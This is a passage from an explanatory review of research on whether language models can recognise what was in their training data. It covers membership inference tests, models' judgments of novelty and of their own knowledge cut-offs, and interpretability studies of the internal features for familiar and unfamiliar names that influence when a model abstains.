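Each *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and *n* is the number of tokens. The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 nats to the sum, and one with probability 0.1 adds 2.30. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so an unusually low loss suggests that a text is a member of the training data. However, the loss is also low on text that is easy to predict.

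Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, tested this idea on OLMo 2 and Pythia, two model families with public training text, using sentences with known numbers of copies in that text. The members were 162 sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six novels, including *Pride and Prejudice* and *Moby Dick*. Most of the non-members were the same kind of sentence with one word replaced by a near-synonym, such as "cottage" for "house". A search found none of the non-members in OLMo 2's main pretraining corpus.

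With OLMo 2 1B, the loss test had an AUROC of 0.60 on these ordinary sentences. It did no better on sentences with more copies, scoring 0.66 on those with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 on those with 10 to 99, and 0.57 on those with 100 to 999.

On 12 famous lines with a median of 1,192 copies, the same test scored 0.83, with a wide uncertainty range (0.65 to 0.98) because there were so few lines. The score also depended heavily on the non-members. When Nik Khah replaced the edited lines with newly written modern sentences, the score rose to 0.94 with the same members and model.

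Even a reliable score of 0.83 would be hard to interpret, because famous lines are common in every large collection of text and may also be easy to predict for other reasons. To isolate the effect of exposure, a test has to vary the number of copies of the same sentence in the training data.

### One sentence, two model families

Nik Khah did this by giving the same sentences to OLMo 2 and Pythia models, whose training data often contain very different numbers of copies of a sentence. For example, one sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about 100 times in OLMo 2's data and about 10 times in Pythia's, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared 5 times in OLMo 2's and 14 times in Pythia's.

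For each of 747 sentences, the test used the difference between the two models' losses and the difference between the logarithms of the two counts. If exposure lowers the loss, a model's loss should be relatively low on sentences that appeared more often in its training data than in the other model's, so the two differences should be negatively correlated. Sentence difficulty largely cancels out because both models are tested on the same words.

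The rank correlation was about −0.08 for models with around 7 billion parameters. This was statistically significant, but exposure accounted for less than 1% of the variation. For models with around 13 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.07 and just short of significance.

These figures come from comparing sentences only with others from the same book. Comparing whole books gave a correlation of −0.94 for the 7-billion-parameter pair, but with only six books, this could easily have another cause. For example, one family may predict Melville's prose better because its training data contains more writing from that period.

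### What a one-word edit measures

One way to make a non-member is to replace a single word in a member (a text from the training data) and leave the rest unchanged. Even so, the original had a lower loss than the edited version in at least 92% of pairs at every model size, with a median gap of about 0.4 nats per token.

A gap of 0.4 nats per token means that each token of the original was, on average, about 1.5 times as probable as a token of the edited version (*e*^0.4 ≈ 1.5). These ratios multiply over a sentence. For 15 tokens, the total gap is 15 × 0.4 = 6 nats, which makes the original about 400 times as probable (*e*^6 ≈ 400).

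In the smaller models, the gap was about the same for sentences with one copy in the training data as for sentences with a hundred, so Nik Khah concludes that it mostly measures how well the words fit rather than memory. "Quite a week" is more natural than "rather a week", whether or not the model was trained on Austen. A test that picked the version with the lower loss would be right over 90% of the time but would still be a poor test of membership. Word choice probably also contributes to the score of 0.60 on ordinary sentences, since most of the non-members there were edits of this kind.

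The largest model, OLMo 2 13B, may be an exception. Its gap was 0.33 nats for sentences with fewer than 10 copies, 0.57 for those with 100 to 999, and 0.93 for the famous lines. The uncertainty ranges of the first two figures overlap, and the famous group has only 12 lines. Still, larger models generally memorise more, so these results may understate the trace in today's much larger models.

### Adding documents by coin flip

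A more direct approach is to add randomly chosen texts to the training data and measure what changes. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, did this with OLMo 2 1B. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The documents in each pair were similar in length and difficulty, and one of them, chosen by coin flip, went into the training data.

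The researchers then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's pretraining with the chosen documents included. They compared the result with its "twin", a model the Allen Institute had already released that was trained on the same data without those documents.

In the 4,832 pairs of new documents where one was added to the training data once, its log-probability rose by an average of 0.022 nats per token as a result. This made each token about 2% more probable, far less than the 50% difference that the author's word choice made in Nik Khah's test. The added document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, but the effect was too small, compared with the ordinary variation between documents, to show whether any particular document had been in the data.

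Without the twin, the loss test had an AUROC of 0.519, barely above chance, and the best alternative reached 0.566. Comparing the model with its twin raised the AUROC to 0.767, but a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unused documents still detected only 3.8% of the added ones.

The model also assigned higher probability to documents it had never seen when similar ones were added to its training data. For scientific papers left out of the training data, log-probability rose by 0.042 nats per token, almost twice the further gain from including the paper itself (0.023). A text can therefore seem familiar mainly because the model was trained on similar ones.

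The effect of seeing a document once also fades. Documents added early in this stage kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end. Later tuning to turn the model into a chat assistant weakened the effect much less, leaving 89% of the average.

### Repetition makes a difference

The effect in Banaei and colleagues' experiment grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. They could identify 6% of scientific papers after one copy, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, using the twin for comparison and allowing a 1% false alarm rate. These percentages are rough because the experiment had only about 100 pairs for each number of copies above one.

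Eight copies is far fewer than the roughly 1,000 that Nik Khah's loss test seemed to need. But Banaei and colleagues used whole papers rather than short sentences, added them late in training, and had an almost ideal model for comparison. A model answering a user's question has no such comparison model, so the results obtained without one are a better guide to what it could detect.

Repetition also makes a model more likely to reproduce a text word for word. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) gave models the start of a training passage and checked whether they produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Olmo 3 did so in 0.2% of attempts for passages that appeared once, 0.9% for those that appeared 2 to 9 times, and 2.8% for those that appeared at least 10 times. For another open model, Comma, the rate rose from about 1% to 48.5% at ten copies, although only 26 passages were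 in that group. Exact reproduction doesn't prove that the text was in the training data, though. After Liu and colleagues deleted every exact copy of certain passages and retrained their model, it could still complete many of them.

A model's answers can therefore reflect how often a name appeared in its training data, but training on a sentence a few times barely changes the model's loss on it. If the loss is a good guide, the model has very little information for judging whether that sentence was in its training data.

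### Asking a model what it has read

In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025), Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 a passage from a book along with three paraphrases and asked which one was "verbatim from your training data". They repeated each question with the four options in all 24 possible orders, following *DE-COP* (2024), a method for detecting copyrighted books in training data. If the model chose the original often enough, they counted the passage as part of its training data.

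One test used 600 passages, some from popular books that were probably in the model's training data and others from books published after its cut-off. Of the passages the test flagged as training data, 58.4% came from the popular books. Flagging every passage would have achieved 51.5%, so the model's answers added only a little information.

The same model did much better on an indirect test. The researchers hid the name of a character in the passage and asked GPT-3.5 to fill it in. They counted a passage as part of the training data if the model got at least two names right. Of the passages flagged this way, 85.5% came from the popular books, but the test found only 48% of the passages from those books. So GPT-3.5 could often supply a detail from a book even though it was almost unable to pick out which wording it had been trained on.

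This comparison has limits. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and OpenAI has not published its training data. The popular books also differ from the later ones in age and fame, so general knowledge about well-known stories may explain some of the name test's success. The question mentions training data, but the model could answer it by choosing the passage that sounds least like a paraphrase.

Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, used the same four-option format on technical books from O'Reilly Media and got a stronger result. They averaged each model's success over all paragraphs in a book, then compared books published before and after the training cut-off. On paywalled text, GPT-4o reached an AUROC of 0.82, while GPT-4o Mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.56 and 0.54.

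GPT-4o may have done so well partly because it is larger than GPT-4o Mini, which has the same cut-off date, and larger models tend to memorise more. Averaging over the hundreds of paragraphs from each book may also have helped. Banaei and colleagues found a similar effect when they pooled documents, with AUROC rising from 0.767 for single documents to 0.99 for groups of 20. But Rosenblat and colleagues had only 24 books for GPT-4o, with an uncertainty range of 0.60 to 0.96, and they later discovered that two of the supposedly unseen books were contaminated.

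Indirect questions also work well for people's names. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, used techniques from police interviewing to ask models about a person, supplying only a few clues. They trained a classifier to decide, from how similar the model's answers were in meaning, whether information about the person had been in the training data. The AUROC reached 0.97 for people and was lower for organisations. The approach relies on a model giving more information about people who appeared in its training data, and doesn't depend on the model's own report of whether it knows them.

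### Membership tests that find more

A model may have retained a text even when its loss on that text is only weak evidence of this. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* that a model's weights hold more information about its training data than its ordinary outputs show. Their method gives the model the beginning of each candidate text and uses reinforcement learning to reward it for producing something close to the real ending. They expected texts from the training data to be easier to reconstruct.

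On papers from Olmo 3's training data, the method reached an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.71 for the loss test. However, the papers outside the training data were later ones, so differences in subject or style may have made the two groups easier to tell apart. A harder comparison used earlier and later versions of Wikipedia articles, chosen to keep such differences small. The method scored 0.61 on these and the loss test 0.46, which is worse than guessing. The method is still an improvement, but a score of 0.61 leaves most individual cases uncertain.

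In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined why this kind of training helps. They took a model that had already learned a set of mathematics problems and compared what a probe could recover from its activations with what its output layer could predict. The reconstruction training barely changed what the probe could recover about problems the model had seen relative to those it hadn't. It made the output layer worse at predicting solutions overall, but less so for the problems the model had seen. This fits the idea that the method mainly exposes information that was already there.

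Dai and colleagues also trained probes to recognise members of the training data directly. The best probe scored 0.78 on Wikipedia text split by date, well above the score of a classifier given only the words. On two sets of examples from the post-training data of Tulu 3, an open chat model, the best scores were only 0.55 and 0.61.

Membership is much easier to detect when developers fine-tune a model on a small, narrow dataset. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) measured whether the correct token still had an unusually high probability when the model predicted the wrong one. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, this method reached an AUROC of 0.98. It caught 66% of the training examples at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method.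 With the larger Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on news articles, it caught 47%.

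## Can models recognise unfamiliar fields, new kinds of task and events after their training?

Researchers can count how often a name or sentence appears in public training data, but they cannot count a field or kind of task this way, because a new task can consist entirely of familiar parts. Most studies therefore use newly invented tasks or fields, or events after a model's training cut-off.

When a model correctly says that something is new, it may have inferred this from a clue, such as a date later than its cut-off, or it may have detected the novelty, meaning that its reply depends on a familiarity signal produced by the input itself. Psychologists make a similar distinction for people. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, a study of models' confidence judgments, describes a theory that people judge their own performance from features of the task, the setting and their experience of doing the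 task. Of these, only the experience of doing the task resembles detection.

### Rating problems for novelty

In a small informal test, the developers of a puzzle benchmark had nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rate 13 problems for novelty from 1 to 100. Five problems were easy, such as counting the r's in "strawberry", and five were very hard, graduate-level science questions that the developers believed were in the training data. The other three were newly invented variants of games and puzzles. The models generally rated the new variants somewhat higher than both the easy problems and the science questions, so they were probably not just rating difficulty.

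This is weak evidence of detection. The developers have kept the three new problems secret, and they did not check whether the training data contained anything similar. Their prompt also mixed novelty with interest, describing 1 as "mundane, boring" and 100 as "extremely interesting, novel". Even without these weaknesses, the models could have inferred the answer. The description of a Battleship variant has to state the changed rules, and a model that knows the usual rules can see the difference.

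A single score on a 100-point scale may also be hard to interpret, because models may favour one part of the scale. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) had models score the novelty of research ideas and found that they mostly chose the upper-middle categories and avoided "not novel". Those scores were for novelty to a research field, but a similar bias could affect ratings of what is new to the model.

### Predicting success on a task

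A model that recognised an unfamiliar kind of task might expect to do badly on it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate, before trying, their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they could not.

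Working on a task did not reliably help models predict whether they would succeed. On 500 longer software tasks, the researchers asked ten OpenAI and Claude models to estimate their chance of success again after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models predicted success significantly better at the end than at the start. These experiments measure awareness of difficulty rather than novelty, since Python is familiar to all these models.

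Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested four models on more varied tasks. The models predicted a missing column in tables of medical, financial or survey data. A model's rating of its own skill, based on a description of the task, was a relatively unreliable guide to its performance. The spread of its predictions was more informative, partly because a model that cannot do a task sometimes gives nearly the same answer for every row.

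Recognising the field would not have been enough to predict performance either. For GPT-4o mini, differences between datasets explained 19% of the variation in performance, and the rest was variation between tasks that used the same dataset. The datasets' share rose to 53% when the researchers adjusted for how predictable each column was. In Ezra, Weizman and Azaria's *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), models were also generally poor at predicting whether they would find a question difficult or refuse to answer it.

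Training a model to predict its own accuracy improves its predictions, but less on topics far from those it was trained on. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models, each with a probe attached, to predict their chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly. On topics left out of this training, the correlation between predicted and true accuracy averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the models' stated confidence before this training.

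For questions close to the training examples, the predictions followed true accuracy. For more distant ones, they followed the consistency of the model's answers more closely:

consistency = 1 − H ÷ ln M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over them. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always chooses the same one. Suppose a model gives a wrong option a probability of 97% and the other three, including the right one, 1% each. Its consistency is 0.88, but its accuracy is only 0.01. Accuracy predicted from consistency would therefore be high even though the model is almost always wrong, which is when a warning is most needed.

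"Distant" questions here are unlike those used in this extra training, but the model may have seen similar ones earlier in its training. The experiment therefore does not test whether models recognise unfamiliar inputs. It does show that a model can learn to judge its accuracy in one field without being able to do so in another.

### An invented field of medicine

Many tests with unfamiliar material measure only how well models perform, not whether they recognise the material as unfamiliar. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) used simple, randomly generated languages to separate novelty from complexity. Large models did worse on these languages than n-gram models, which only count how often symbols follow one another. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) found that models often misused private code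 libraries absent from their training data, even when given the exact documentation. *LLM Probe* (2026) tested models on Tigrinya, a language with few digital resources.

Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) invented a field of medicine around an imaginary organ, the Glianorex, and generated textbooks and exam questions about it. Some of these questions also appear in MetaMedQA, a medical test that includes "I don't know or cannot answer" among the options. In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models on MetaMedQA and found that they consistently failed to recognise the limits of their knowledge. Hills (2025) reports in *Could you be wrong* that the best of them, GPT-4o, recognised those limits only 3.7% of the time.

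*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 identified 56.2% of the unknown or unanswerable items in MetaMedQA, compared with 25.9% for GPT-4.1 nano, an older and much smaller model. However, some of these items may be unanswerable for reasons other than novelty, such as missing information.

GPT-4o may have detected that a disorder was fictional even though its first answer did not show this. Hills gave it a question about "Glianorex Hyperactivity Disorder", and it chose one of the patients described. When he asked "Could you be wrong?", it replied that the disorder appeared to be hypothetical or fictional. It also recognised that a disease of Hills's own invention was made up, so it probably wasn't just relying on having read about the Glianorex. But his question prompts the model to doubt its answer, and Hills did not test rare real diseases for comparison,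 so the disorder's odd name could also explain the reply.

### Deciding which requests are possible

In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) asked each of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write 450 tasks it classed as possible for itself and 450 it classed as impossible, with a reason for each impossible one. They then gave each model 400 tasks of each kind to attempt or decline. No model's decisions matched its earlier classifications more than 80% of the time.

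The models were least consistent about context and time. GPT-4o wrote tasks meant to be impossible because of missing or incoherent context, but later declined only 36% of them for that kind of reason. For tasks meant to be impossible because of time, which included both vague time settings and events after the cut-off, the rate ranged from 24% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 88% for Mistral Large.

These figures measure consistency rather than correctness. A model could misjudge a task the same way twice, or it could write a feasible task when asked for an impossible one and then rightly complete it. The test also can't distinguish inference from detection, because a model can reject a task about a future event based on the event's date alone.

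### Why models misjudge their own cut-off

To use a date as a clue, a model needs a rough date for the end of its training data. It can repeat a date its developers taught it, take one from the prompt or estimate one from what it learned in training. Estimates are likely to be too early because people keep writing about events for years, so the training data contains relatively little about the last few months before the cut-off.

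The published results of Pęzik and colleagues include 23 models whose developers state a cut-off. When asked for their own cut-off, 17 gave an earlier date than their developers stated, and the other six gave the same date. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models both answered September 2021, which is almost three years too early. This was GPT-3.5's cut-off, so they may have learned this date from old ChatGPT replies in their training data.

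Three of the six models that matched were Llama 3 models that answered December 2023. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) points out that Llama's chat template, the standard text that software adds around a user's message, gives that date as the cut-off. The models may have read the date there, so a correct answer does not prove self-knowledge.

A model's stated cut-off describes its training data, but its effective cut-off depends on what it can recall, which varies by subject. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation and share prices. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to around chance after mid-2021, but on Pęzik and colleagues' news questions, its last sharp drop came in September 2023. Models probably recall news stories better than a single month's exchange rate because many more articles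 repeat them.

### Flagging later events

Models differ greatly in how often they say they don't know about events after their cut-off. Pęzik and colleagues told models to write "I don't know" if they did not know an answer. For events after the last sharp drop in accuracy, Gemma 3 4B declined 13% of questions, the lowest share of any model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99%, the highest.

Some of these questions give the date of the event, so a model can infer that it is too recent. Others give no date, such as one asking when the actor Adan Canto died. To flag that question, a model has to notice that it has no record of his death, but it could just as easily assume that he is still alive. The published rates combine both kinds of question, so they do not show how much of the success comes from noticing missing knowledge rather than from reading the date.

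Qian and colleagues provide a better test, because they compare what models claim to know with what they can answer. They asked about each fact in a multiple-choice question, then repeated the question with two versions of every option, one with "I know this value" and the other with "I do not know this value" followed by a best guess. They excluded numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure, which left a chance score of about 27%.

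The table shows how often models denied knowing a fact, and how often they had got those facts right in the plain version. "Before" and "after" refer to the point where each model's measured knowledge ends.

| Model | Denied, before | Correct when denied, before | Denied, after | Correct when denied, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 75% | 100% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57% | 53% | 96% | 34% |
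| GPT-4o | 60% | 37% | 97% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 31% | 78% | 27% |

GPT-5 said it knew none of the facts from after its boundary. Every question named the month, so the model could have inferred this from its cut-off date without recognising the facts as unfamiliar. Dates are much less help before the boundary, where GPT-5 denied knowing almost half the facts, even though it had answered three-quarters of those correctly.

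Even among facts from the same period, GPT-5's accuracy was 18 percentage points higher on those it claimed to know than on those it denied knowing, and GPT-4o's was 39 points higher. The models could be partly detecting which facts they don't know, but the type of fact may also explain some of the gap. GPT-5 claimed to know only 5% of the share prices but got 59% of them right, so it may have learned a general rule that models don't know share prices.

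### Changing the date but not the question

If a model's claims to know an event's outcome depend on dates, changing the date should change those claims even when the question stays the same. Qian and colleagues tested this by telling models to answer as if it were the end of the month before the event in the question. The rate of such claims fell from 39% to 1% for GPT-5, while its accuracy barely changed (76% to 75%). The rate also fell for GPT-4o (33% to 4%) and Llama 3.3 70B (63% to 0%), but rose for DeepSeek V3.2 (37% to 46%).

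The instruction is partly a request to play a role, so GPT-5 was not necessarily mistaken about its knowledge. Still, someone testing its forecasts on past events would see correct answers labelled as predictions and might conclude that the model could predict the future.

An implausible date can also make a model reject familiar questions. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, researchers searched for values of "today's date" that would most harm performance. Dates in 1941 and 1963 lowered Llama 3.2 3B's scores on two standard tests by about 20 percentage points, largely because the model refused to answer. Realistic dates had no clear effect. When the researchers changed the knowledge cut-off printed in the prompt to 1900, so that the false dates came after it, the losses shrank to 0 and 5 points. Since the questions stayed the same, the refusals depended on how the two dates compared rather than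 on whether the questions were unfamiliar.

Models can also make this kind of mistake without a false date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) gives the example of Google's Nano Banana, which described December 2024 as in the future even though its documented cut-off was June 2025.

More recent models still tend to give outdated answers, even when they know about a change. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged many local areas. On one set of questions about areas that had been absorbed into others, 12 of 16 models gave only the old information at least 89% of the time when the prompt contained no date. The other four, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, did so 6 to 70% of the time. Their rates fell to between 0 and 38% when the system prompt gave a date after the reform. A date contains no information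 about the mergers, so these four models must already have learned about some of them. An outdated answer is therefore weak evidence that an event was missing from a model's training data.

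## What inside a model separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones?

Researchers often can't tell from a model's reply whether it detected that something was new or inferred this from a clue, such as a date. To help distinguish the two, they can record the model's activations as soon as it has read a name, before it writes anything, and alter them to see whether the reply changes. These experiments, mostly on the names of people, places and works, have found familiarity signals that influence whether a model answers or abstains.

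### Splitting activations into features

Activations are hard to interpret one number at a time, because each number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of simpler parts, called features. For each token, it finds an approximation of this form:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ + b

Here x is the list of activations and b is a constant. Each d is a feature's direction, a fixed list of numbers as long as x, and each a measures how active that feature is. There are many more features than activations, but nearly all the features are inactive (a = 0) for any given token.

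The autoencoder calculates each a from a weighted sum of the activations and sets it to zero if the sum falls below a threshold. During training, it learns weights, thresholds and directions that keep this cost low:

cost = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the squared difference between the activations and their reconstruction, x̂. The second is a penalty for every active feature, and λ sets its size. The penalty discourages the autoencoder from spreading each concept over thousands of features, so many features become active on only one recognisable kind of text. Researchers infer what a feature represents by reading passages on which it is active, so its label is always an interpretation.

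Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels. If one of those features separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones, it is more likely that the model uses the distinction.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched for such features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took almost 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the 2B and 9B models supply facts about each one, such as a film's director or a city's country. They labelled an entity "known" to a model if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

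These labels describe what a model could recall, not what its training data contained. The researchers acknowledge that a model could correctly guess some facts about an unfamiliar entity, or fail to recall the particular facts they asked for about a familiar one.

They then recorded the activations at the last token of each name, when the model has read all of it. Using sparse autoencoders that already existed for every layer, they gave each feature a score:

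separation score = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.7 (0.8 − 0.1). Reversing the subtraction identifies features that mark known names.

A feature might separate known from unknown players but not known from unknown songs. The researchers therefore ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of entity. They also excluded any feature that was active on more than 2% of random tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the best "known" feature was active on Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". The best "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Both features also responded to kinds of names that were not used to select them, such as companies and monuments.

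As a further check, the researchers used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cut-off. The table shows how often each model's best features were active on these titles.

| Model | "Unknown" feature active | "Known" feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The features respond in the right direction to real names, not ones made up for the experiment. But if used as a detector, the "unknown" feature would have missed 24 to 47% of the new songs. Some of these misses may be reasonable, since a new song can share its title with an older song or an everyday phrase. The check also didn't include older songs for comparison, so it can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate.

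### Why the middle layers do best

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the separation scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The features that worked across all four entity types were also concentrated in the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B.

Probes give similar results. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) labelled a question as known if a model answered it correctly every time and unknown if it never did. Its probes' accuracy rose quickly from the early to the middle layers. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, trained probes on the Pythia models to tell real names from invented ones, and these probes worked best at layers just before the middle of the network.

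The likely reason is that a model has to combine the parts of a name before it can recognise it. Most names consist of several tokens, and "Michael" alone doesn't distinguish "Michael Jordan" from "Michael Batkin". In Gemma 2, attention heads, which move information between tokens, combine the parts of a name at its last token in the early layers. Heads in later layers then retrieve facts from that token. A signal based on the whole name can therefore appear only after the parts are combined, and it is most useful before the facts are retrieved.

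### Changing the signal to change the answer

A feature can separate known names from unknown ones without affecting what the model writes. Steering tests for an effect. While the model is running, researchers add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations:

new x = x + α × d

The number α sets the strength and sign of the push. Ferrando and colleagues applied this to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions about unknown entities. The model already abstained on some of them. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it abstain on almost all of them, and also made it decline to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature slightly reduced abstentions. In one case, the model first declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but invented an answer after the push.

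The researchers also edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction. The model then abstained far less often, which is better evidence than the push alone that it normally uses this direction when it abstains.

The required strength varied. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unaltered model answered Berlin. At a strength of α = 200, it replied that it had no access to such information, and at 500 it called him a professional soccer player. The main experiment used strengths of 400 to 550, which make the added vector about twice as long as the activations. Such a large change could have effects that the feature never has in normal use.

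Effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, strengthening the "known" feature did not reduce abstentions at all.

The autoencoders were trained on the base models, which had been pretrained but not yet tuned to abstain. Their features still controlled abstention in the chat version, so Ferrando and colleagues suggest that tuning reuses a signal that pretraining had already produced.

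The same signal had much less influence on the model's direct reports of what it knew. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Steering moved this preference in the expected direction, but only slightly. A model can therefore abstain partly because of a familiarity signal and still answer poorly when asked whether it knows an entity.

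### Attention to the name

Ferrando and colleagues also examined how the signal might affect the way the model retrieves facts. Some of Gemma 2 2B's later attention heads copy facts from a name to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. One of these heads, for example, promoted "NBA" and "Clippers" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard. The heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones.

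Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced attention to a name, even a known one, and strengthening the "known" feature increased it. The "unknown" feature may therefore make the model less likely to answer partly because it makes facts about the name harder to retrieve.

To check whether any large push would have the same effect, the researchers compared each model's top features with ten random ones. The "known" feature raised attention significantly more than all ten in both Gemma models, and more than seven of them in Llama 3.1 8B. The "unknown" feature lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but more than only one in Gemma 2 9B. The second-best "unknown" feature in that model lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten.

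### Claude's default is to abstain

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million features replace some of the original components, then traced which features strengthened or suppressed others on a given prompt.

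Michael Batkin was the example of an unknown person. Claude wrote "pickleball" when it continued a sentence about his sport, but when a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, it said it could find no definite record of him.

In the chat, a group of "can't answer" features was active. Features that respond to almost any prompt in the chat format activate this group, so the researchers conclude that Claude abstains by default. A second group, for unfamiliar names, also appears to be active by default whenever a name occurs, and it strengthens the first. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and Claude replies "Basketball".

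If this account is correct, Claude abstains unless something in the name is familiar enough to switch the default off, so it does not need to detect that a name is new. This would explain how a model can respond sensibly to a name that was not in its training data, even though it cannot have learned a feature for that name.

Interventions mostly supported the account. Strengthening the "known answer" features made Claude name a sport that Batkin plays, sometimes chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes led to replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". However, activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make Claude decline to answer the question about Jordan, and many interventions had to be very strong. Lindsey and colleagues infer that they found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their method gives satisfying insight for about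 a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes.

### Half-familiar names

This default can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact the user wants. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the project, it answered that it could not confidently name one.

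With Karpathy's name, several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were active, though less so than with Jordan's. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude abstained. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes this kind of error as a misfire, in which the name is familiar enough to switch off the default and the model then has to produce something plausible.

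A name of intermediate familiarity may therefore be riskier than a completely new one. The evidence is a single case in an older model, but false recognition is still common. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14 to 20% of the synthetic control names as specific people. Nobody has checked whether the same mechanism causes these errors.

The kind of fact a model is asked for may also matter. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) found that models often answered questions about invented subjects. Its hypothesis concerns relations that a model represents with a simple formula, like the one Merullo and colleagues used to get from a subject to an object. Such a formula can produce a plausible object for any subject, so the model may find it harder to notice when it has no information about the subject.

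### Does the signal increase with popularity?

If these signals come from exposure, they should vary in degree, since some names occur in the training data a hundred times as often as others. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested this on the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, covering ten levels of popularity by Wikipedia page views. The test also included 240 invented names that were valid in Polish but that a search had found no sign of.

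Twelve models each read a one-sentence question asking who or what a name referred to. For each model, Brzezinka trained a probe on the activations at the end of the question to tell the most popular names from invented ones. The probes separated real names from invented ones in every model family. The table gives the rank correlation between the probes' scores and page views for the real names, which shows how well the scores tracked popularity.

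| Model family | Training | Correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik (4 models) | Mainly designed for Polish | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM (3 models) | Existing models trained further on Polish text | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma-4 (2 models) | Multilingual | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 (3 models) | Multilingual | About 0 to 0.11 |

Size does not explain the difference. Qwen3 14B scored 0.11, while the smallest Bielik model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.35.

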